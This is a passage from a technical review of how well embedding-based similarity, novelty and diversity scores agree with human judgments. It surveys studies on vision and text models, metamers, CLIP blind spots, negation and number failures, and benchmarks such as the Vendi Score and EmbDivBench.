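A single score can hide different kinds of error. To separate them, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected judgments from 473 people in a dataset called Levels, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, later published in *Nature*). Some of its triplets compare pictures from broadly different categories, some require subtle distinctions within one category, and some test whether people and models detect the boundary between classes. The table gives the models' scores before the researchers retrained them on human-like judgments, and guessing would score 33%.

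| Kind of triplet | Models | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions | 46.0% to 57.7%, with one model at 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundaries | 70.4% to 93.7% | 89.2% |

The last column shows how often one person gave the same answer as the majority of the others. Models can exceed this figure, as the classifier ViT-L did at class boundaries, because the researchers scored them against the majority answer, which is steadier than any one person's. A model that always predicted the majority answer would score 100%, so the models' shortfall on broad categories is larger than the comparison with 61.9% suggests.

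Training helps explain the pattern. A classifier has to tell a lizard from a frog, but its task doesn't require it to place both closer to a fish than to a fern. ViT-B, a smaller classifier, scored 36.1% on broad categories, barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that handle both images and text, did only about as well as the better image models, or slightly better.

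Muttenthaler and colleagues also timed the participants, assuming that people take longer over choices they are unsure about. The correlation between the models' uncertainty (how evenly matched the three similarities were) and human response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 for broad and fine triplets, and between 0.21 and 0.43 for triplets at class boundaries. A near-tie between embedding distances is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would find the comparison difficult.

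ViT-B, for example, places lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs share textures, colours or backgrounds. If a reference set contained many plants but no animals, the first photograph of a lizard could get a low novelty score. This would be missed novelty, because a person would see the lizard as the first animal in the set. If the set instead contained dogs and fish, the lizard could lie far from all of them, which would be false novelty for someone who only cares whether a picture shows an animal.

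The problem should shrink once the reference set includes lizards, since the results at class boundaries suggest that a classifier places a new lizard near the others. The errors are likely to be worst for items from classes missing from the reference set, which are often the items people use a novelty score to detect.

Newer image models have a similar weakness. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared six models, including DINOv3 and SigLIP, with several sets of human judgments. The models generally matched human judgments less well on broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, than on fine similarity, such as how alike two species of butterfly look.

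### The same answer for different reasons

A model can also choose the same odd one out as a person while relying on a different property. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind the choices. They computed the answers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, to 20 million triplets and searched for a small set of dimensions that could reproduce them. They did the same for 4.7 million human answers from a larger release of the THINGS data. They needed 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for the people.

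Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from the network, judged whether each one concerned meaning, appearance or both. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being an animal or a kind of food. The network relied much more on appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or on mixtures of appearance and meaning. Four other networks also leaned towards appearance, although CLIP, which learned from images with captions, did so less strongly.

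One of the network's dimensions seemed to match the human "animal" dimension, but it gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Across all pairs of objects, the similarities derived from the network had a correlation of 0.55 with those derived from people.

People and models can disagree about which item is the odd one out when similarity in appearance doesn't match similarity in meaning. Given a lettuce, a cucumber and a fire engine, a person comparing by meaning and a model comparing by colour would both pick the fire engine. Given a lettuce, a tomato and a green frog, the person would pick the frog and the model would pick the tomato. Good agreement on the first kind of triplet therefore doesn't show that they will agree on the second, and a search for unusual items may turn up many of the second kind.

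### Words and sentences

For text, measured agreement depends heavily on which items people compare. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, built a website where people see two pairs of items and choose the more similar pair, so guessing would be right half the time. The items are words, pictures or a mixture, and 115 people made 25 judgments each, or 2,875 in total.

Seven text embedding models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the comparisons between pairs of words. Five multimodal models, which place text and pictures in a shared space, averaged 52% to 57% across all kinds of comparison. They did best when both pairs were pictures, at 58.5% to 63.5%, and worst with words alone, where some fell below 50%.

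The participants did not agree much with each other either. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. Participants were not unanimous on any of the 75 comparisons judged by at least 11 people. The spread of those answers implies that two random people would agree a little under 60% of the time.

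The choice of words probably explains much of the models' low scores. Li and colleagues took the vocabulary of an existing test and paired the words at random, so the words in most pairs had little in common. A participant might have to decide whether "bread" and "lawyer" are more alike than "river" and "anger". People often share no answer to such questions that a model's answer could be compared with. The low scores are therefore weak evidence either way about whether the models judge similarity well.

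El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a much more favourable result in *HUME*. They gave people and 13 text embedding models the same tasks from 16 existing datasets: rating how similar two sentences are, classifying texts, grouping them and ranking documents by relevance. People averaged 77.6% and the best model 80.1%. On English sentence similarity, people scored 83.1 and the best model 88.5. A score of 100 would mean ranking the sentence pairs in exactly the order given by the dataset's own ratings.

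Both results can be right, partly because the two designs use different standards. *Aligned Machine* compares models with the choices of its participants. *HUME* compares both people and models with the datasets' existing labels, so people lose points whenever they disagree with a label. A model can outscore them by learning patterns in the labels. When two people sorted scientific preprints by subject, they agreed with each other no better than chance. People scored 49.2% on that task and the best model scored 84.6%, but an interdisciplinary paper may belong equally well in several groups.

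The items also differ. Datasets of sentence similarity usually range from near-paraphrases to unrelated sentences, and a model can get a high correlation by getting the large differences right. Suppose people rank six pairs of sentences from 1 to 6, and a model ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/(6 × 35) = 0.83, about what people scored in English. But the model would get every answer wrong if it were asked only to compare the first pair with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. Comparing random pairs of words is closer to this second test.

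A novelty score can rely on *HUME*'s result more for some comparisons than for others. A near-copy and a text on another subject differ greatly, and the better embedding models distinguish many such pairs well. But farthest-point selection, which repeatedly picks the item farthest from everything chosen so far, often has to rank items that are all unlike the existing ones. People may not agree on that ranking, so the top choice could depend largely on the model.

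Results also varied by language. On Arabic sentence similarity, the human score was 67.5 and the best model's was 40.9. On the Russian data, the best model scored higher than humans, 69.5 to 58.7, but El Assadi and colleagues found faults in that dataset. Their human scores are rough because each task had only 20 to 50 items and the annotators were three of the paper's co-authors, all men aged 20 to 35.

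### Agreement between models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging on one way of representing the world as they grow and learn from more data, even when some learn from images and others from text. If they are right, the choice of embedding might eventually stop mattering. They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the image model.

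*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more items. The overlap between the models' nearest neighbours was 13.5% with 1,024 items but only 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

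Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in equally large collections, which suggests that the smaller overlap between images and text was not simply due to a harder test. The overlap between images and text held steady when the neighbourhood was defined as the nearest 1% of all items, and so grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

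Missing detail in the captions explained only part of the difference. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer together, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between models of the same kind. Stronger language models had tended to be closer to the image model, but this trend weakened among recent ones, which did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge without coming correspondingly closer.

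A nearest-neighbour novelty score relies on this fine structure when the reference set is large. A photograph of a familiar car in an unusual pose might look new in an archive of images, while its caption looks old in an archive of text. Both results could be reasonable, since the pose can be new when the make is not.

Two image models could agree closely with each other and still differ from people, for example by both placing lizards near plants. Still, what models share is a useful clue to human judgments. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the similarities in each of 162 image models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Raters could find a common theme in 96% of the most widely shared dimensions but in only 22% of the least shared. Models with more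 of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better.

But the dimensions unique to one model contributed about as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. So a substantial part of the distance between two pictures comes from dimensions that other models don't share and that people mostly cannot interpret. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy explained how many widely shared dimensions it had.

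### Larger and newer models

Size had little influence on how well language models' similarity judgments matched people's either. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 openly available models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, which of two objects was more like a third. They collected 35,000 answers from each model about 128 objects from THINGS, and used those answers to build a map of the objects to compare with a human one. Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without that training, and this difference mattered much more than size.

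Scale helps more on tests that go beyond similarity. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 through 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning about physical events, causes, other people and moral questions. Larger and newer models matched human answers more closely, but the best explained only 59% of the variation in average human responses to text and 58% for images. By comparison, responses from one half of the human participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's responses for text and 95% for images.

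The last two studies used models' answers to questions, whereas novelty scores normally use distances between embeddings. *HUME* allows a direct comparison, because El Assadi and colleagues also asked nine language models to rate sentence similarity. None of the nine did better than the best embedding model, which scored 77.1, or people, who scored 76.5. The best language model scored 75.0, and GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, scored 73.0.

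## Pairs built to separate models from people

A model's embedding distances can match human judgments for most pairs of items and still not reflect one kind of difference at all. In an ordinary collection, items that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. A photograph of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right will normally show different dogs in different places, so their embeddings lie apart even if the model doesn't encode direction. To test whether it does, researchers need two photographs that are alike in almost every way except direction.

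Researchers can also start from the model and search for items that it places close together but people tell apart, or that it places far apart but people regard as the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe complementary failures in which a network is too insensitive to changes that matter and too sensitive to changes that don't. The first failure makes a novelty score miss items that are new to people, and the second makes it mark familiar items as new.

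### Images that match inside the model

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images that a network could barely distinguish from a given photograph. They took the word "metamer" from research on human perception, where it means physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical. Their procedure had three steps:

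1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations (the numbers the network computes) at one layer.
2. Run an image of random noise through the same network.
3. Adjust the pixels of the noise image to bring its activations closer to the recorded ones, and repeat until they nearly match.

Later layers receive input only from the matched layer, so their activations for the photograph and its metamer nearly match too. A novelty score based on the distance between the two images' embeddings, taken from the matched layer or any later one, would be close to 0.

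People then sorted the metamers into 16 object categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. For all ten standard networks tested, people's accuracy fell to near chance on metamers made from the last layers, and many of these images looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as they had classified the originals. Two speech networks gave a similar result with spoken words.

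Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object because almost anyone can see that two images differ in some way. A network that recognises chairs may reasonably ignore the exact pixels, but if it ignored only what people ignore, its metamers of a chair would still look like chairs. Like classifiers trained with labels, networks trained without them by contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo-v2 had unrecognisable late-layer metamers.

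Other networks usually failed to recognise these late-layer metamers too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. A second embedding model might catch many of the differences that the first one misses. Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. Across 26 vision models, accuracy on distorted photographs had a correlation of −0.16 with how recognisable the metamers were to people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

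Jacobsen and colleagues reached a similar result with a network that can run backwards. It outputs 1,000 class scores and a remainder that the classification doesn't use. They combined the class scores of one image with the remainder from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a common classifier. A search over pixels produced the same failure in ResNet-152, which can't run backwards.

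Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards class scores that predict the label but doesn't require them to reflect all the evidence for it. The rest of the output still contained the missing information, so a distance computed from the whole output would be greater than 0, even though one computed from the class scores alone would be 0.

Making a network less sensitive to small changes has mixed effects on this problem. Feather and colleagues found that training on images with small, deliberately misleading changes made metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. But Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that such training can make classifiers more likely to miss changes to what an image shows. These findings are compatible because a network that learns to ignore all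 small changes will also ignore the few that matter to people.

### Photographs that CLIP places together

Metamers are artificial, but similar failures occur with real photographs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, trained on captioned images, and below 0.6 in DINOv2, trained on images alone. If one photograph in a pair is the only precedent, the other's novelty score is below 0.05 with CLIP and above 0.4 with DINOv2.

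The researchers inspected the differences and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. The differences fell into nine groups: orientation, the presence of a feature, an object's state, quantity, position, colour, physical structure, written text and viewpoint. Captions may explain part of the pattern, since a caption is more likely to mention a dog than the direction it faces.

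Larger models trained in the same general way removed only some of these blind spots. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten of them on 15 pairs from each group and counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both images to the right descriptions. The average rose from 19.3% for an original CLIP model to 39.3% for the best newer model. Some models reached 73.3% on state and 66.7% on colour, but none exceeded 26.7% (four of 15 pairs) on orientation or text. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a historical baseline.

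The search could find only differences that DINOv2 detects, so it would miss any that both models miss. Swapping the two thresholds would presumably reveal blind spots in DINOv2. The human score shows only that people can see the difference when a question points to it. Someone collecting pictures of dog breeds might well consider the two directions the same.

### Small changes that move an embedding far

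A learned distance can also register changes that people cannot see. This failure is easiest to produce with images, because an attacker can change many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. LPIPS, a widely used measure of how different two images look, compares the activations they produce in a neural network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) started with cases where people and such measures agreed on which of two images was more like a third. After imperceptible changes, people's judgments stayed the same, but the measures often reversed their ranking. *R-LPIPS* (2023) attributes this to the underlying networks, which are sensitive to small perturbations and make any distance built from their features sensitive too.

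Fitting a distance to human judgments doesn't prevent someone from deliberately raising it, even if it agrees well with people on natural images. DreamSim is a learned image distance that its developers tuned to human similarity choices. *LipSim* (2023) describes an attack on it using 500 images from ImageNet. An exact copy of an image has distance 0 from the original, but the attack raised the average distance between originals and altered copies to about 0.6, which is large for DreamSim.

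Readers can see any change to a text, so the closest equivalent is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but moves the embedding. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states the search as an optimisation problem. Given a text x, find the x′ that does the following:

maximise ‖e_M(x′) − e_M(x)‖ while keeping ‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η

Here e_M is the embedding under attack, e_P is a second embedding that stands in for a reader's sense of meaning, and η is the largest allowed change in meaning. A successful attack shows that the two embeddings disagree, but a person still has to check that the meaning has been preserved.

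In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to rewrite texts in eight ways, including paraphrasing, summarising and translating. Human annotators rated how well each rewrite made the intended change while preserving the meaning, averaging 4.09 out of 5. For most kinds of rewrite, the rank correlation between this rating and how far the embedding moved was only about −0.20. Embeddings often moved substantially even when annotators judged the rewrite faithful.

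That correlation probably understates how well the embedding tracks meaning. Most ratings were high, so there was little variation to correlate with, and a highly rated expansion may add details that should change the embedding.

### Negation, roles and numbers

For text, researchers can change one part of the meaning and keep most of the wording. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used software that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. From "The snake bites the tiger" it can produce "The tiger bites the snake". Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that averaged fixed word vectors would give them identical embeddings. Two annotators checked 200 edited sentences and judged that at least 98% differed in meaning from the originals.

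Li and colleagues then measured how often 29 models placed the edited sentence at least as close to the original as a real paraphrase. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) later used the same kinds of edit in a different comparison, with 17 models, some of them recent. It tested whether a translation of the original sentence lay closer to the English original or to the edited English version. The table shows how often the models scored the edited sentence as the closer match. The *ALEE* figures are averages across its models on a test set covering 200 languages, where guessing would give 50%.

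| Edit | Preferred to a paraphrase (*Sentence Smith*) | Preferred to the original (*ALEE*) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation ("believes" to "doesn't believe") | 29% | 16% |
| Antonym ("good" to "bad") | 31% | 20% |
| Swapped roles | 21% | 21% |
| Broader term ("penguin" to "bird") | 9% | 21% |

Negation was one of the two most confusing edits in *Sentence Smith* but the least confusing in *ALEE*. Differences in shared wording probably explain much of this. In *Sentence Smith*, the negated sentence keeps nearly all the original words, while the paraphrase it is tested against may keep few. In *ALEE*, the two English sentences are usually compared with a sentence in another language, so neither has much of an advantage in wording. This fits Frias's earlier finding that reversals no longer look closer than restatements once the two are matched for shared words. The tests also used different models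 and filters for the edited sentences, so wording may not be the whole explanation.

The *ALEE* averages include many languages that are rare in training data, so they are lower than they would be for common languages alone. The best model on this test set, a multilingual version of E5, chose wrongly about 10% of the time. Newer and larger models were not always better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding was 80% accurate across three test sets, while LaBSE, an older and far smaller model, reached 88%. In one of the test sets, accuracy was about 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

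Models that place text and sound in one space have trouble with negation too. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that in two of them, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to its own paraphrase. In one model, adding or removing a negation moved the embedding only 12% as far as naming a different sound.

Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 models, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, while models of the older type averaged 51%. Accuracy also depended on the number's format. NV-Embed-v2 was right 74% of the time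 with decimals such as 0.8 but 49% of the time with four-digit whole numbers.

To pass this test, the model has to place 20% on the correct side of "over 15%", which is more than a novelty score requires. A novelty score only has to distinguish 20% from 5%. An embedding could put the two answers far apart and still fail the test.

### One instruction in a novelty score

Suppose a reference set contains the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and a new instruction replaces "withhold" with "administer". Frias reports a cosine similarity of 0.9608 for this pair, so the new instruction's nearest-neighbour novelty score is at most 1 − 0.9608 = 0.039, whatever else the set contains.

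A faithful rewrite can easily score higher. Frias also tested the same embedding model on 15 rewrites that preserved the meaning of an instruction and 56 edits that broke it:

| Change to an instruction | Cosine with the original | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| "Withhold" to "administer" | 0.9608 | 0.039 |
| Faithful rewrites | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0.007 to 0.131 |
| All meaning-breaking edits | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 0.0003 to 0.168 |

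A cut-off low enough to count the "administer" instruction as new, such as 0.03, would also count the faithful rewrite that scored 0.131 as new. No cut-off works well, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Even when Frias chose the best cut-off using the test data, average accuracy over the two kinds of change was only 57% on one set of texts and 55% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

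Embedding distance was worse at detecting a change from "must" to "should" than at detecting negation. When Frias compared edited instructions with faithful rewrites, negation moved the embedding further than the rewrite did in about 43% to 44% of comparisons. Weakening "must" to "should" never did so in one set of texts, and did so in only 12.5% of comparisons in the other. Choosing a different model can help when a reversal and a paraphrase share equally many words with the original. The two strongest models placed the reversal farther away in 79% to 90% of those comparisons.

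Misleading near-copies also stay close to the originals in larger collections. In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, Karim (2026) altered statements from law, medicine, patents and finance, for example by changing a dose of 500 mg to 5000 mg. In pools of 5,000 texts, the altered version was among the ten nearest to the original for 82% to 100% of the statements. Karim tested only one model, the older E5-Large-v2, and omitted the text prefixes it normally takes. Ranking the altered version this high isn't always an error, since someone searching for contradictory clauses would want to find it.

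### How often such pairs occur

Built pairs show that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary data. Noise images that match a photograph's activations are unlikely to turn up in any archive. CLIP-blind pairs are real photographs, but the researchers chose extreme cases, so the 150 pairs can't be used to estimate what share of all pairs CLIP misjudges.

The failure rate on built pairs depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases, one that kept most of the original words and one that kept far fewer. On a combined measure where 1 is perfect, LaBSE scored 0.97 with the first collection and 0.54 with the second.

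The effect on a novelty score depends on how common the difficult pairs are in the data. If one new item in 1,000 is a near-copy with the meaning reversed, missing them all affects 0.1% of items. But in a log of edits to medical instructions, half the items might be near-copies that change something important, and the same model could miss most of what a reviewer needs to see.

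## Diversity scores checked against human ratings and known categories

A diversity score combines the distances between all the items in a set, so it can be accurate for the set even when some of those distances are wrong. Researchers find out how often a score is accurate by comparing it with human ratings or testing it on sets whose diversity they already know.

### More diverse in which respect?

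In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) first checked whether people can tell which of two sets of pictures is more diverse. They, most of them at Google DeepMind, generated pictures for ten pairings of a concept with an attribute, such as flowers with colour. They arranged the pictures into three kinds of set, which for flowers were roses in eight colours, eight kinds of red flower, and eight kinds of flower in eight colours. Expert annotators saw two sets side by side and chose the more diverse one, called them equally diverse, or said they could not answer.

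The answer key was valid only if annotators were judging the chosen attribute, which for flowers was colour. When the question named no attribute, their answers matched the key 30.0% of the time for sets of four pictures and 26.7% for sets of eight, about the rate expected from guessing. Naming the attribute raised agreement to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, asking annotators to count the distinct colours (or materials, or backgrounds) before choosing raised agreement to 77.9%.

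The unnamed version of the question has several defensible answers:

| Sets compared | More diverse by colour (the key) | More diverse by kind of flower | More diverse counting both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roses in eight colours; eight kinds of red flower | Roses | Red flowers | Tie |
| Roses in eight colours; eight kinds in eight colours | Tie | Eight kinds | Eight kinds |
| Eight kinds of red flower; eight kinds in eight colours | Eight colours | Tie | Eight colours |

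Someone who judged by kind of flower would get all three comparisons wrong, and someone who gave both attributes equal weight would get one in three right, which is close to the observed 30%. The low score therefore shows that the annotators weren't all judging by the attribute the researchers had in mind, but not that they were guessing or even that they disagreed with one another. Which set is more diverse depends on the factor of variation being judged. In the first comparison, the roses are more diverse by colour but less diverse by kind.

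A diversity score still produces a number, but its embedding gives colour and kind fixed weights, so the score cannot match every column of the table.

Even when the attribute is named, human counts don't always match the intended variety. In one set meant to show chairs made of many materials, all the annotators counted only three or four materials. The prompts had asked for different materials, but some of the chairs looked alike.

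### How often the Vendi Score matches people

In the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues compared five image generators on 86 pairings of a concept with an attribute, such as apples with colour. They generated 20 images per prompt and combined them at random into sets of eight. Five people judged each comparison. They were told which attribute to judge and completed the counting step. Including the pilot runs, the project collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people. Annotators agreed closely in every comparison of two generators, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

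The researchers then checked how often the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items, agreed with the annotators on which set was more diverse. They left out pairs that the annotators had called equally diverse, so guessing would be right half the time. The score matched the annotators about 65% of the time. The choice of embedding made no significant difference. The options were DINOv2, CLIP, two image classifiers, and PaLI, which takes in a picture and a question together.

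The score's accuracy rose to about 80% when the annotators' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, which happened in about 24% of the data. That implies an accuracy of roughly 60% or less on the other comparisons. The score was also poor at recognising ties. Sets that people called equal should have similar scores, but given one tied pair and one untied pair, the tied pair had the smaller difference in score less than 60% of the time with every embedding, where guessing would give 50%.

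Large differences were easier, perhaps because a generator whose output lacked diversity had usually produced almost the same image repeatedly, which most embeddings can detect. The Inception network, an older image classifier, did well on the generators' images but poorly on the constructed sets, where one attribute changed while another stayed fixed. If the background changes and the animal does not, a score can show that the animals are all alike only if the background doesn't affect it.

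Albuquerque and colleagues tried to steer PaLI's embedding by pairing each picture with a question such as "What is the color of the apple?" These questions did not consistently improve results over an irrelevant one, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", which suggests that the text had little effect on the embedding. Asking a general-purpose model to make the whole comparison worked much better. When told which attribute to judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the answer key on sets of eight more often than the human annotators did.

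The Vendi Score was more dependable for ranking generators than for comparing two particular sets. Human raters judged Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 the most diverse. In the three configurations examined most closely, the score never reversed a significant human finding about which of two generators was more diverse. Many of its errors on single comparisons probably cancelled out over the 86 prompts. The choice of embedding still had some effect. With the ViT classifier, Imagen 3 scored as significantly less diverse than at least one rival, even though ViT had been the most accurate embedding on the constructed sets.

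### Variety, balance and disparity

People who agree to compare topics can still mean different things by diversity. In 2007 Andy Stirling divided diversity into three components. Variety is the number of kinds in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread across the kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Adding chess articles to a newspaper archive on football and tax increases its variety. If football articles outnumber all the others, evening out the numbers increases its balance. Replacing football, rugby and hockey with football, tax and chemistry increases disparity, although the number of topics stays at three.

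A single score mixes these components. The table gives scores for large sets of articles, assuming that articles on the same topic have identical embeddings and that unrelated topics have a cosine similarity of 0.

| Set of articles | Change from the first row | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated topics, equally common | | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| Eight unrelated topics, equally common | More variety | 8.00 | 0.88 |
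| Four unrelated topics, one with 85% of the articles and three with 5% each | Less balance | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Four related topics (cosine 0.5), equally common | Less disparity | 2.93 | 0.38 |

Both scores fall when balance or disparity falls, so a low score doesn't reveal which of the two is responsible.

Researchers can test a diversity score on sets whose diversity they control. Tevet and Berant (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, proposed checking whether a score rises and falls with a "diversity parameter", a single setting that controls some aspect of the diversity of generated text. One example is temperature, which determines how often a language model picks less likely words. But they found that adjusting such settings mostly changed the form of the text and not its meaning, so a score could pass a temperature test by measuring only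 wording.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, controlled the topics instead. Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, tests 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items. One part uses simulated vectors, and the other uses sentences from Wikipedia, with each article's topic category standing in for the meaning of its sentences. For each component, the researchers built sequences of five sets in which only that component increased:

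- Variety rose from 10 topics to 50, all within the same ten broad domains.
- Balance rose from a set in which one topic supplied half the items to one in which all 50 topics were equally common.
- Disparity rose as the 50 topics came from 10 domains, then 20, and finally 50.

A measure passed if it put the five sets in the right order. The researchers report each measure's agreement with that order as a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

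No measure was specific to one component, even on the simulated vectors. To count as specific, a measure had to have a correlation of at least 0.9 with one component and no more than 0.2, in either direction, with the other two.

The measures did worse on real text than on simulated vectors. Six reached at least 0.9 on all three components in the simulation, with little variation between repeated runs, but none did so on Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, lost about half of its average correlation, probably partly because it changes so little as topics are added. If the topics are unrelated and equally common, going from 10 to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98. A few new topics that happen to lie close to the old ones could be enough to make the set with more topics score lower.

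Some alternatives held up better on the Wikipedia sentences. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly the distances from each item to the others are spread, averaged 0.88 over the three components. Chamfer distance, the mean distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, averaged 0.82. It amounts to averaging a nearest-neighbour novelty score over the set. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. A measure based on the volume that the embeddings span, similar to the reward that led a model to recommend eleven different cities, fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity. DCScore, which estimates how easily each item can be told apart from the rest, also fell short of 0.9 on at least one component, although *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it follows human judgment better than earlier measures.

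Changing the embedding changed some of these results. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, a small sentence model, but reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With a third model, E5, it was strong on balance and weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. When Su and colleagues used an embedding trained to represent writing style, the measures could not detect the differences in meaning. This is expected, since sentences on 50 topics can all share the same encyclopedic style.

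Known categories are an imperfect standard too. One of the researchers checked 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics was filed under prisons because he invented a metal detector that prisons use. The share of these errors was similar across the five levels, so they probably made every measure less accurate without favouring any particular order.

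The test of disparity has a more serious weakness. "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" belong to different domains, so they count as far apart in the benchmark, although a reader would call them close. The researchers also chose domains and topics whose labels lay far apart in Qwen3's embedding, which may have made the topics easier for embeddings to separate than ordinary ones. Nobody rated the finished sets, so a perfect correlation would show only that a measure follows Wikipedia's categories, not necessarily human judgment.

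### Why agreement varies between studies

In other studies, diversity scores match the reference judgments from about half to almost 90% of the time, partly because they measure similarity in different ways. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 scores on sets of sentences that language models had written from a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They computed the Vendi Score both from shared sequences of words and from embeddings. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, the word-based version agreed with the reference ratings 49.0% of the time and the embedding-based version 79.3%. Changing the formula made much less difference, as mean pairwise distance between embeddings reached 76.9%.

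Most of that advantage came from text that nobody would normally want. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately included illogical sentences and sentences with shuffled words:

| Score, for sentences by GPT-4-turbo | Coherent sets | Nonsensical or shuffled sets |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score from shared word sequences | 73.4% | 28.8% |
| Vendi Score from embeddings | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Mean pairwise distance between embeddings | 72.3% | 80.7% |

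On coherent sentences, mean pairwise embedding distance did no better than word overlap. For the other two language models in the study, embeddings did better than word overlap on coherent text by about two to ten percentage points.

Nonsensical sentences also got higher embedding diversity scores than sensible ones. Mean pairwise distance averaged 26.8 for ordinary sentences and 42.0 for grammatical but illogical ones, so someone using the score to choose between a sensible set and an absurd one would often pick the absurd one. The accuracy figures don't reflect this error, because the researchers compared coherent sets only with other coherent sets and corrupted sets only with other corrupted sets.

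The choice of formula can still determine which set scores as more diverse when variety and balance are involved. One kind of set contained two ideas, each expressed twice, and another contained one idea expressed three times and a second idea expressed once. Mean pairwise distance was lower for the uneven set (17.5 against 20.0), as most people would probably expect. But Chamfer distance was higher (9.5 against 3.1), because the only sentence expressing the second idea had no close neighbour and raised the average.

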